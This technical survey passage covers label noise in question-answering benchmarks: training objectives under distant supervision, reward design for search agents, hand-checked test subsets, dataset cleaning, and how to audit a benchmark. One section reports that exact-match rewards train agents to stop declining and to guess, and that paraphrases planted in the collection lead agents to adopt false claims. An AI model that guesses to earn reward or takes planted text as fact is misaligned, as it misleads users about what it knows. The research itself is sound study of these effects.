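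Removing the pooling network lowered exact match on the Wikipedia development set from 52.2% to 46.5%. That set is noisy, and the answer-string filter that selected its documents favours strings that recur, so the filter may account for part of pooling's advantage. On the verified subset of the test questions, the full model scored 58.9% and the earlier baseline 44.2%. However, the full model read up to 6,000 words of each document and the baseline read 800, so pooling may not explain the whole gain.

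### Shared normalisation across paragraphs

Neural readers of this period handled one paragraph at a time, so a system for long documents had to compare answers from different paragraphs, usually by taking the one with the highest raw score. Clark and Gardner point out that training on one paragraph at a time does not require those scores to be comparable, since adding the same number to every score in a paragraph leaves the probabilities unchanged.

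Suppose a model gives the right answer a score of 2 in one paragraph and the only other candidate a score of 0. The right answer then has a probability of 88% within that paragraph, so its loss is small. If two wrong answers in a second paragraph both score 7, the system will return one of them. A model trained only on paragraphs that contain the answer string may never learn to lower those scores. In one of Clark and Gardner's examples, the question was "Who was Warsz?", and their model was more confident in "Maria Sklodowska-Curie" from another paragraph than in a correct phrase about a medieval nobleman.

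Their solution, shared normalisation, trains on several paragraphs from the same document at once, including some without the answer string. The probability that the answer starts at position i becomes

p(i) = exp(sᵢ) / the sum of exp(sⱼ) over every position j in all the sampled paragraphs

and the end position works the same way. In the example, the right answer's probability drops from 88% to 0.3%, so the loss is large and training pushes the wrong scores down. The loss itself is MML, summed over all the start positions that match and, separately, over all the end positions. A reader can therefore learn to prefer a good match in one paragraph to a spurious one in another.

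Clark and Gardner measured the effect of MML alone before adding shared normalisation. On the noisy web part of TriviaQA, the exact-match score rose from 50.2% to 56.2% when they trained on the sum over all matches instead of one randomly chosen match. Min and colleagues found MML barely better than first-match training on the Wikipedia part, so a random match is probably a worse training target than the first one.

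The full system, with a new network and shared normalisation, reached 66.4% exact match on the web test set and 64.0% on Wikipedia, compared with 53.8% and 51.6% for the pooling model of Swayamdipta and colleagues. Both test sets are noisy, but the system also beat the pooling model by 17 points on the verified web questions and 9 on the verified Wikipedia questions, so its gains did not come only from fitting noise.

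The clearest test of shared normalisation used whole articles from SQuAD, where people wrote the questions and answers. As the systems read more paragraphs, every training method Clark and Gardner tried except shared normalisation eventually lost accuracy. Shared normalisation reached its best F1, 72.4%, at 15 paragraphs. Clark and Gardner suspect that label noise harmed one of the weaker methods, which made a separate yes-or-no decision for each position. That would make sense, because such a model is trained to give a yes for every spurious match.

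Better training objectives can't fix every error. Of the 200 errors Clark and Gardner examined on the web development set, 40.5% occurred because the document lacked sufficient evidence and 17% because the answer key omitted the right answer. Since the system got about a third of the questions wrong, better reading could not have raised its score on roughly a fifth of all questions.

### One good match per paragraph or per document

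Shared normalisation allows an objective to choose among all the matches in a document, but it doesn't settle what the objective should assume about them. Cheng and colleagues compared three assumptions with BERT. In each case training maximises a sum of log probabilities:

- every match is right: Σ log p(match), over all matches
- every paragraph with a match has at least one right match: Σ log(the sum of p over the matches in the paragraph), over all such paragraphs
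- the document has at least one right match: log(the sum of p over all matches in the document)

The last method is MML over the whole document. If the first mention of Gordon is in a paragraph of its own and the other two are in the next paragraph, the paragraph assumption gives a loss of −log 0.10 − log 0.50, or 3.0. Most of that loss comes from the paragraph with only a spurious match, so training pushes the model to give that match a higher probability. Under the document assumption the loss is 0.51, and the model can reduce it without giving the first paragraph any probability.

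| Assumption | TriviaQA, Wikipedia part (F1) | NarrativeQA (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|
| Every match is right | 65.2 | 59.4 |
| One right match per paragraph | 72.4 | 60.1 |
| One right match per document | 75.3 | 59.2 |

Among models that compute probabilities over the whole document, the document assumption gives the best development scores on TriviaQA, where many paragraphs contain the answer string by accident. NarrativeQA summaries are short and people wrote the answers for them, so paragraphs rarely contain the answer string without supporting the answer. The paragraph assumption does slightly better on NarrativeQA, probably because it gives the model more positive examples, but scores there differ by only about a point from best to worst.

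On TriviaQA, a model using the document assumption beat a paragraph-level model by 2 to 3 points of F1 on questions whose answer string occurred more than five times, but by only 0.6 to 1.4 points on the rest. This would be expected if the gain came from ignoring spurious matches, although the development set is noisy too.

Cheng and colleagues also found that hard EM is not always better than MML. Hard EM did better when each paragraph was treated separately, as Min and colleagues had done, but MML on complete answer spans did better when probabilities were computed over the whole document. The best variant in every setting was MML applied separately to start and end positions, which is also how Clark and Gardner trained.

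Combining a paragraph-level and a document-level objective gave an F1 of 75.7% on the full Wikipedia test set, 4.3 points above the best earlier system. The lead was 4.9 points on the verified subset, whose questions a person had checked.

### Weighting and contrasting passages

When a question comes with dozens of retrieved passages, most of them may be useless. Lin, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *Denoising Distantly Supervised Open-Domain Question Answering*, add a selector that weights each paragraph before a reader extracts the answer:

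p(answer | question) = Σᵢ p(answer | question, paragraph i) × p(paragraph i | question)

The reader can use either the probability of the most likely match in a paragraph or the summed probability of all the matches. Like MML, this objective rewards any way of reaching the answer string. The selector learns to favor paragraphs in which the reader already finds the string, so early errors can make both worse. An extra loss term also keeps the selector close to weighting all paragraphs that contain the string equally, which encourages it to keep some paragraphs whose matches are spurious.

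The selector still raised exact match on TriviaQA, from 42.6% for a version that weighted every paragraph equally to 48.7%. The gains were smaller on two other sets of quiz questions with retrieved text, from 38.5% to 42.2% on Quasar-T and from 55.6% to 58.8% on SearchQA. A program had paired the questions with the text in all three sets. The gain was less than a point on WebQuestions and a set of TREC questions, where people had supplied or curated the answers. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the small size of those training sets, which is plausible, but some of the larger gains could also have come from fitting noise.

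They also compared this jointly trained selector with one trained separately to recognise paragraphs that contain the answer string. On SearchQA, the separate selector ranked such a paragraph first slightly more often (59.2% against 58.9%), but the joint system answered more questions correctly (58.8% against 57.0%). Checking for the answer string therefore did not measure whatever made the joint selector's choices more useful to the reader.

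In the contrastive method of Bian and colleagues, each training passage x has a confidence weight w between 0 and 1, and the ordinary loss becomes

−w × (log p(start) + log p(end))

The passage weights w start from BM25 scores, and training repeatedly updates them with the formula new w = 0.8 × old w + 0.2 × z, where z comes from the model's predictions. One option is to set z to 1 for the most likely passage and 0 for the rest, which makes the method a gradual form of hard EM.

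Two further losses use passages as negative examples. The first takes passages that contain the answer string but that the model rates as much less convincing, and pushes the question's vector away from the answer's vector in those passages. This is meant to break shortcuts such as answering "when" with any date. The second takes passages that resemble a doubtful one but lack the answer string, and pulls the doubtful passage towards them. For a question about the capital of Nicaragua, the weight of a passage about Lake Managua fell from 0.119 to 0.032, while the weight of the passage naming Managua as the capital rose from 0.099 to 0.352.

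Bian and colleagues report that the method can outperform supervised models, but this depends on the test. On Natural Questions with hand-annotated passages, the method raised the exact-match score from 48.7%, for training on every match, to 52.2%, still far below the 63.0% of a model trained on the human labels. On TriviaQA with the dataset's own passages, it scored 78.5%, against 71.5% for the model they call supervised. But TriviaQA has no human-marked answer positions to train on, and training on every match already scored 78.4%. The largest gain over training on every match, from 49.9% to 58.0%, came on TriviaQA with passages that were retrieved by BM25 and not checked for evidence.

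### Rewards for search agents in 2025 and 2026

Newer systems use language models that write their own search queries, read the results and decide when to answer. They typically learn by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at a question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. *Search-R1*, an influential system from 2025, uses exact match as its reward. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) defines this reward as 1 for an answer that matches the key and 0 for any other answer.

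Like MML, the reward does not depend on where the answer came from. An agent that reads only about "Gordon of Khartoum" and answers "Gordon" gets the same reward as one that finds the account of his death.

Some methods also reward evidence, but they check only whether it contains the answer string, so they reward spurious matches too. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025), AutoRefine gives a reward if the agent's summary of its evidence contains the answer in the key. *SIGHT* (2026) gives a reward of 0.2 for evidence that contains this answer when the final answer earns no reward.

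Errors in the answer key also distort the rewards an agent receives during training. *SearchGym* (2026) found that 12.75% of Search-R1's training data had outdated answers, such as India's rank among the world's economies. Other answers were wrong. In one case, an agent that finds the correct biography and answers "Prime Minister" gets no credit, which teaches it to disregard the text it retrieved.

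*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) measured how much wrong answers harm reinforcement learning, though on reasoning problems instead of questions about documents. It replaced a share of the right answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. When up to 30% of the answers were wrong, test performance mostly stayed close to that of a model trained only on right answers. Above 30%, the effect depended on the model and the subject. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even when 70% of the answers were wrong, but they did worse on graph problems when 50% were wrong.

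*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no such safe range. Accuracy in mathematics fell steadily as the noise rate rose, and the loss was already measurable at 20–30%. At 50%, several algorithms designed to cope with noise still finished 3.1 to 7.3% below ordinary training on clean data. The findings are partly compatible, because a result "close to" the clean one can still include a small measurable loss. The kind of error should also matter. A wrong answer in the key that the model never gives teaches it nothing, because every attempt gets the same reward, but a wrong answer that the model often gives is rewarded each time.

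In *A²Search*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) measured how often answer keys in question-answering data are incomplete. They had five search agents answer each of 49,938 training questions 16 times. Four language models then judged whether the agents' evidence supported answers that were not in the key. An answer was accepted if three of the four models agreed, and in a sample of 100, people endorsed the accepted answers 96% of the time. By this method, 19.3% of the questions from Natural Questions had another valid answer, as did 27.6% of those from MuSiQue, where each question requires several facts. One MuSiQue question asks who owns the record label of the singer of "What Kind of Love". The key has Warner Music Group, but the singer, Rodney Crowell, also recorded for a label owned by Sony.

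They trained the same model with and without the extra answers and scored both by F1 over the full list of answers:

| Training key | Model size | Four multi-step sets | Four general sets | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 3 billion parameters | 35.8 | 45.2 | 38.2 |
| All valid answers found | 3 billion parameters | 43.1 | 49.9 | 43.1 |
| One answer | 7 billion parameters | 44.4 | 52.6 | 44.6 |
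| All valid answers found | 7 billion parameters | 48.4 | 55.0 | 48.1 |

AmbigQA, one of the four general sets, is the best test because people added alternative answers to its key. Most of the other keys list only one answer per question, so a valid alternative counts against the system. The gains come partly from the more complete training key and partly from the fact that the model trained on all the answers can give several itself. The 7-billion-parameter version gives 1.51 per question on average. If two answers are equally likely and the key has only one of them, giving one earns an expected F1 of 0.5, while giving both earns 0.67.

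Exact-match rewards have another cost, which Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, measured. They removed the supporting passages from the collection and told the agents that they could decline to answer. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model declined 47% of the time before training with Search-R1's method and only 3–14% of the time afterwards, a change that took less than 100 steps. A wrong answer and a refusal both earn 0, so any guess with a chance of matching the key is worth making. If a wrong answer cost λ instead, an answer with probability p of being right would pay only when

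p − λ(1 − p) > 0, that is, when p > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the agent should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. On a noisy test set, an agent that has learned never to decline will also have a higher guess rate.

The reward also encourages agents to stop searching at the first passage that states an answer. When Yang and colleagues added eight paraphrases of a false claim to the collection, Search-R1 made 1.9 searches per question instead of 2.5 and switched to the false answer on 66% of the questions it had previously got right, compared with 61% for the model it was trained from. Agents that found the original source still adopted the false claim about a quarter to a third of the time, while those that didn't find it did so 70–85% of the time.

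One training method gives the agent the full reward only if it answers correctly and retrieves the supporting passage, and a smaller reward for a correct answer without the passage. Combined with practice on examples of careful searching, this cut the switching to about 30%. The reward requires a known supporting passage for every question, which MuSiQue provides and TriviaQA does not.

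## What hand-checked test sets show, and how to correct a noisy score

A higher score on a noisy test set can come from better reading or from a closer fit to the errors in the answer key. Testing on questions that people have checked helps show which. TriviaQA has had both checked and unchecked test questions since 2017.

### TriviaQA's verified subset

Joshi and colleagues scored three systems on both the full test set and the verified subset, which contains the questions their annotator answered correctly from the documents. The simplest system picks a random title from the Wikipedia articles attached to the question. The second, a classifier, ranks phrases from sentences that share a word with the question. The third, a neural reader called BiDAF, receives only the first 800 words of each document. The table gives exact-match scores in per cent, and its last row gives the share of items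 whose answer string occurs in the text BiDAF received.

| System | Wikipedia, full | Wikipedia, verified | Web, full | Web, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random title | 12.74 | 15.41 | not given | not given |
| Classifier | 22.45 | 27.23 | 24.00 | 30.17 |
| BiDAF | 40.32 | 44.86 | 40.74 | 49.54 |
| Answer string within BiDAF's reach | 82.82 | 86.81 | 82.95 | 89.99 |

BiDAF scored 4.5 points higher on the verified subset for Wikipedia and 8.8 points higher for the web. Part of the gain comes from removing questions that no reader could answer from the documents. But the subset also leaves out any question the annotator gave up on, even if the evidence was there. The annotator probably gave up more often on questions with scattered or indirect evidence, so scores on the subset would be higher even if the full set had no errors.

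The last row of the table gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. The answer string is within BiDAF's reach more often in the verified subset. If BiDAF had been equally good at every question within its reach, that difference alone would have raised its score to 42.3% on Wikipedia and 44.2% on the web, accounting for about two fifths of each gain. Not all of this is due to selection, since a stray mention of the answer may tend to come later in a document than the real evidence does.

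On the web part, the two scores also weight questions differently, because Joshi and colleagues score each web document separately. The full test set has 65,059 documents for 9,509 questions, nearly seven each, while the verified subset has 769 documents for 733 questions. A question with many search results therefore counts several times in the full-set score and about once in the verified score.

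The verified subset also has only 584 Wikipedia questions. The margin of error on BiDAF's 44.86% is therefore about 4 points either way, so the gain on Wikipedia is only just larger than chance would explain. The gain on the web is less likely to be due to chance.

Joshi and colleagues report that the annotator was right on 79.6% of 986 Wikipedia questions and 75.3% of 1,345 web questions, or about 785 and 1,013 questions. But their table of dataset sizes lists 881 verified Wikipedia questions (297 + 584) and 1,055 verified web questions (322 + 733), and the published figures do not account for the extra ones.

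The estimated guess rate depends on how many of the 986 Wikipedia questions were good. If 785 were good, the noise rate is 20%, and BiDAF must have matched the key on about 23% of the bad questions to score 40.32% overall. If 881 were good, the noise rate is 11% and the guess rate only about 2%. The sample of 100 BiDAF errors favours the higher noise rate. In 22 of them, the evidence was missing or the key was wrong. BiDAF got 60% of the development questions wrong, so such cases make up about 13% of all questions, not counting bad questions where BiDAF matched the key. Because the sample is small, though, the true figure could be as low as 9%.

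Joshi and colleagues also used the annotator's 79.7% as the human score that systems should aim for. That is reasonable on the full set, but on the verified subset the human score is 100% by construction. BiDAF scored higher on the verified questions than on the full Wikipedia set, but its gap to the human score grew from 39 points to 55.

### TriviaQA graded by hand in 2026

Researchers now often use TriviaQA without its documents to test a language model's knowledge and how well it estimates its own certainty. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, had seven models answer from memory and compared automatic grades with their own. The automatic grader first looks for an accepted answer in the model's response. If it finds none, the language model Gemini 3 Flash checks whether the response means the same as an accepted answer.

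Before grading, they removed questions made ambiguous by typos, questions whose answers had changed, such as who the footballer Sergio Agüero's father-in-law is, and questions with nonsensical or offensive accepted answers. They report drawing 450 questions and discarding some, yet 455 remained, so one of these numbers must be wrong. For 256 questions, every system's response contained an accepted answer, and nobody reviewed those responses. They graded the responses to the other 199 by hand.

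| Model | Error rate, automatic grading | Error rate, hand grading |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 13.8% | 11.9% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 24.6% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.7% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 33.6% | 30.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 36.9% | 23.7% |

Ministral moved from last place to fifth, ahead of both Qwen models, and the other six models kept their relative order. Of the 34 Gemini 2.5 Pro responses that the automatic grader had marked wrong, about 14 were right, so about two fifths of the model's apparent errors were grading errors. The same number of grading errors would be a small share of a weak model's apparent errors.

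Every model's error rate fell, and the design made that likely because graders skipped responses that contained an accepted answer. Those responses could be wrong only if the accepted answer was itself wrong or if they contained the right answer by accident, and the graders couldn't find either kind of error without reviewing them.

Hand grading also changed which measure of certainty looked better. Estienne and colleagues compute a cost for each answer from the confidence q that the system attaches to it:

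- right answer: 1 − q
- wrong answer: (1 − q) − log(1 − q)

The penalty is 0.01 for a right answer given with 99% confidence and 4.6 for a wrong one. A few right answers marked wrong can therefore greatly raise the average penalty of a system that was rightly confident. Under automatic grading, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a lower average penalty when its confidence came from the probabilities of the words it produced (0.329) than when it stated a probability (0.465). Under hand grading, the stated probability was better, at 0.185 against 0.278.

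Gemini 2.5 Pro got 95.6% of the questions right without a document. The verified subset guarantees that a document supports the answer, which was enough to test reading comprehension in 2017, when systems knew little beyond their training questions. But a correct answer from a model with this much stored knowledge doesn't show that it used the document.

### Errors in sets that people wrote

Hand-written questions have errors too. For *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) paid crowdworkers to write 53,775 questions that a paragraph seems to answer but does not, and added them to SQuAD to make SQuAD 2.0. A system gets such a question right only by declining to answer. The researchers checked 100 of the new questions from the development set and found that the paragraph did answer 7 of them (95% interval about 3% to 14%).

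They also had other crowdworkers, nearly five per question, answer the whole test set. The majority answer agreed with the key 86.9% of the time by exact match, and people's F1 was 89.5%. Nearly half of the test questions are unanswerable, so a program that declines every question gets 48.9%. The best of the three systems they tested had an F1 of 66.3%, somewhat closer to that program's score than to people's.

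Vendrow and colleagues found a far higher error rate in SQuAD 2.0 when they cleaned samples from fifteen test sets in 2025. They gave each question to several leading language models and read every question where at least one model's answer didn't match the answer key. They corrected wrong keys and discarded faulty questions. The three reading-comprehension sets are SQuAD 2.0, DROP and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two Wikipedia articles. The scores below are averages over 24 models from around January 2025. The "before" scores for HotpotQA and DROP are approximate because they are calculated from rounded figures for the share of errors that cleaning removed.

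| Dataset | Faulty questions | Wrong keys | Share of the 250 sampled | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 66 | 6 | 29% | about 90% | 98.7% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 86 | 4 | 36% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| DROP | 41 | 6 | 19% | about 89% | 96.9% |

Wrong answer keys were rare. Most problems were in the questions, or in keys that listed only one of several good answers. For example, HotpotQA asks which Mexican and American film actress has Ethel Houbiers as her French voice, and the key accepts "Salma Hayek Pinault" but not "Salma Hayek". In SQuAD 2.0, a crowdworker made an existing question unanswerable by changing "is" to "isn't", which produced "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" By the standard of the 2018 check, this question is fine because the paragraph does not answer it, but Vendrow and colleagues discarded it as nonsense. Their 36%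 and the earlier 7% therefore measure different things, and the 7% covers only the unanswerable questions.

Cleaning made some real failures easier to see. OpenAI's o3-mini missed 35 of the 164 remaining SQuAD 2.0 questions, while the average model missed about 10. o3-mini missed only 2 questions on HotpotQA and 3 on DROP.

The cleaned scores are probably somewhat too high. The researchers read only questions that some model had missed, so a wrong answer that every model reproduced would still be in the key, and they describe their error counts as a lower bound. The samples are also small. Four of the 24 models made no errors on HotpotQA's 184 cleaned questions, but a model with a true error rate of 1.6% would do that about one time in twenty. Later users should note which version they have, because the cleaned versions of all three sets changed again on 26 February 2025, according to Hugging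 Face (2025), which hosts the files.

The rates are high compared with the average of at least 3.3% that Northcutt and colleagues estimated for classification sets. A question can have several good answers in many wordings, so its answer key can be wrong in more ways than a photograph's single label from a fixed list. Questions generated by programs are not always worse than those written by people. Vendrow and colleagues discarded only 9 of the 600 logic puzzles in three of the fifteen sets, which a program had generated from rules, but they rejected or relabelled 27 of 300 grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K, which people wrote.

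### Rankings before and after correction

Text-to-SQL systems turn a question into a query in SQL, the language of most databases. The answer key contains a query written by an annotator for each question, and the usual score, execution accuracy, is the share of questions for which the system's query returns the same result as the annotator's. The task involves no document, but errors in the key distort scores as they do in reading comprehension. One recent study measured how correcting half of the key affects a ranking of systems.

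Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, checked BIRD, which was built with double-blind annotation and expert review. An earlier audit had found errors in 161 of 498 questions from part of the set. Jin and Zhu searched for more with a program built on OpenAI's o3 model, had people verify what it flagged, and brought the total to 263 of the 498 (52.8%). The count depends a good deal on how hard the auditors look. It also depends on what they call an error, since 78 of the 263 had an ambiguous question or an unclear output format.

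They then drew 100 questions at random from BIRD's 1,534 development questions, corrected 48 of them, and ran 16 systems on the original and corrected versions. Twelve systems improved and four got worse. CHESS went from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. The systems that had been first and second fell to seventh and eleventh. Systems moved five places on average.

Correcting the key changed marks in both directions for every system, turning an average of 16.4 answers per system from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong. For two questions, the annotator had forgotten to remove duplicates before counting. CHESS removed them, so its answers were marked wrong under the old key. SFT CodeS-15B made the same mistake as the annotator, so its answers were marked right until Jin and Zhu fixed the key.

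Not all the score changes are due to bad answer keys. Jin and Zhu also reworded 19 questions, so on those items a system answers a different question the second time. Of the 13 marks that SFT CodeS-15B lost, 10 were on items where the question or its notes had changed along with the query.

Some reshuffling is expected by chance with only 100 questions. Jin and Zhu checked this by comparing the ranking on the uncorrected 100 with the ranking on all 1,534 questions. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.85. Between the uncorrected and corrected versions of the 100, it was 0.32, which with 16 systems is not clearly different from zero. So the sample represented the full set fairly well, and the corrections caused most of the reshuffling. Corrections usually change rankings much less, as with the relation-extraction systems and the models tested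 on Humanity's Last Exam, but few test sets need half of their items corrected.

### KGQAGen-10k

Scores don't need correcting if the noise rate is low enough, and the knowledge-graph question set of Zhang and colleagues comes close to that level. Their program discarded about 30% of the 15,451 questions it generated. A hand check of 300 of the remaining questions found 289 correct (96.3%, with a 95% interval from about 94% to 98%).

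The table shows Hits@1 on the 1,079 test questions. For the "lenient" column, a second language model marked an answer correct if it meant the same as the key.

| System | Input | Exact | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Question only | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o | Question only | 47.9 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | Question only | 50.1 | 60.0 |
| RoG, built on LLaMA2-7B | Question and knowledge graph | 21.3 | 28.9 |
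| GCR, built on LLaMA-3.1 and GPT-4o | Question and knowledge graph | 52.5 | 62.8 |
| ToG, built on GPT-4o | Question and knowledge graph | 52.6 | 63.0 |
| PoG, built on GPT-4o | Question and knowledge graph | 54.0 | 64.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Question and the needed facts | 73.1 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o | Question and the needed facts | 89.6 | 92.2 |

If the noise rate is 3.7%, GPT-4.1's lenient score of 60.0% is close to its accuracy on the good pairs, which would be 62.2% if it matched the key on none of the bad pairs and 58.4% if it matched on all of them. The uncertainty from sampling 1,079 questions is larger, about 3 points either way. Either uncertainty is too large to rank GCR, ToG and PoG, whose scores are within about a point of each other.

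The differences between rows are more informative than any single score. Searching the graph adds 5 to 7 points to GPT-4o's lenient score, and giving it the right facts adds 35. On WebQSP, where Zhang and colleagues rejected 48% of the sampled pairs, differences of the same size between two systems could come entirely from the bad pairs.

### Checking a benchmark yourself

Someone who has a noisy test set and no clean replacement can still find out a good deal from a few days of reading.

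1. Draw items at random from the whole test set, without regard to which ones a system got wrong. If several systems have scores on the full set, compare their order on the sample with their order on the full set, as Jin and Zhu did.
2. Have two people check each item independently, and record two judgements, whether the answer is right and whether the document supports it. It is better if they answer from the document before they see the key, since a plausible answer on the page is easy to approve.
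3. Compute an interval for each share, not only the percentage.
4. Run every system on the checked items and grade the answers by hand, so that a different wording does not count as an error.
5. Run two weak baselines on the same items, one that sees only the question and one that sees the question and the first sentence of the document.

For the third step, let p be the share in the sample, m the number of items and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. The Wilson interval, which behaves well in small samples, is

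(p + z²/2m ± z × √(p(1 − p)/m + z²/4m²)) / (1 + z²/m)

The WikiSuggest audit by Choi and colleagues found 27 grounded pairs in 50, and the formula gives 40% to 67%. If larger samples had the same share of grounded pairs, the intervals would shrink slowly:

| Items checked | 95% interval for a share of 54% |
|---|---|
| 50 | 40% to 67% |
| 100 | 44% to 63% |
| 300 | 48% to 60% |
| 1,000 | 51% to 57% |

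If a system scores 46% on a set where 46% of the items are bad, its accuracy on the grounded pairs could be anywhere from 0% (if it always matches the key on bad items) to 85% (if it never does). The fourth step narrows this range. The following example uses the three groups from the WikiSuggest audit, but the system's results are invented.

| Group | Items | Answers that match the key | Answers that are right |
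|---|---|---|---|
| Key is right, article supports it | 27 | 17 | 17 |
| Key is right, article does not support it | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Key is wrong | 13 | 2 | 5 |
| All items | 50 | 23 | 26 |

The system's answers match the answer key on 23 of 50 questions, or 46%. It actually answers 26 correctly, or 52%, because wrong keys rejected five right answers and gave credit for two wrong ones. On the grounded pairs it gets 17 of 27, or 63%. The score to report is 52% for how often users would get a right answer, or 63% for how well the system reads, once a comparison with the baselines has shown that it is reading at all.

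The sample is large enough to show that the dataset is bad, but not that the uncorrected score of 46% is too low. Accuracy on the grounded pairs is 17 out of 27, or 63%, but the interval is 44% to 78%, which includes 46%. Measuring that accuracy to within 5 points either way would take about 360 grounded pairs. Since 54% of items are grounded, that means checking about 660 items. The annotators of the reworked WikiReading spent about two and a half minutes per article. At that speed, the job would take one person 28 hours, or two people 28 hours each if both check everything.

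Comparing two systems is harder still. Suppose a second system gets 20 of the 27 grounded pairs right, including five that the first system missed, but misses two that the first got right. Only those seven items help show which system is better, and a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as five to two about 45% of the time. The test set would need several times as many items before a lead of the same proportion meant much.

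The baselines take little extra work because they use the same checked items. If a question-only system does nearly as well as the full system on the grounded pairs, the questions do not test reading, however accurate the key is. For example, GPT-4o scored 90% on FreebaseQA, a very clean set, without the graph. On WikiSuggest, the first-sentence baseline came within 1.4 points of a trained selector. The baselines are also worth running on the bad items. If the question-only system matches the key there as often as the full system does, the full system is probably guessing from the question or from memory. If the full system matches more often, it is using something in documents that do not support the answer, most likely the answer string itself.
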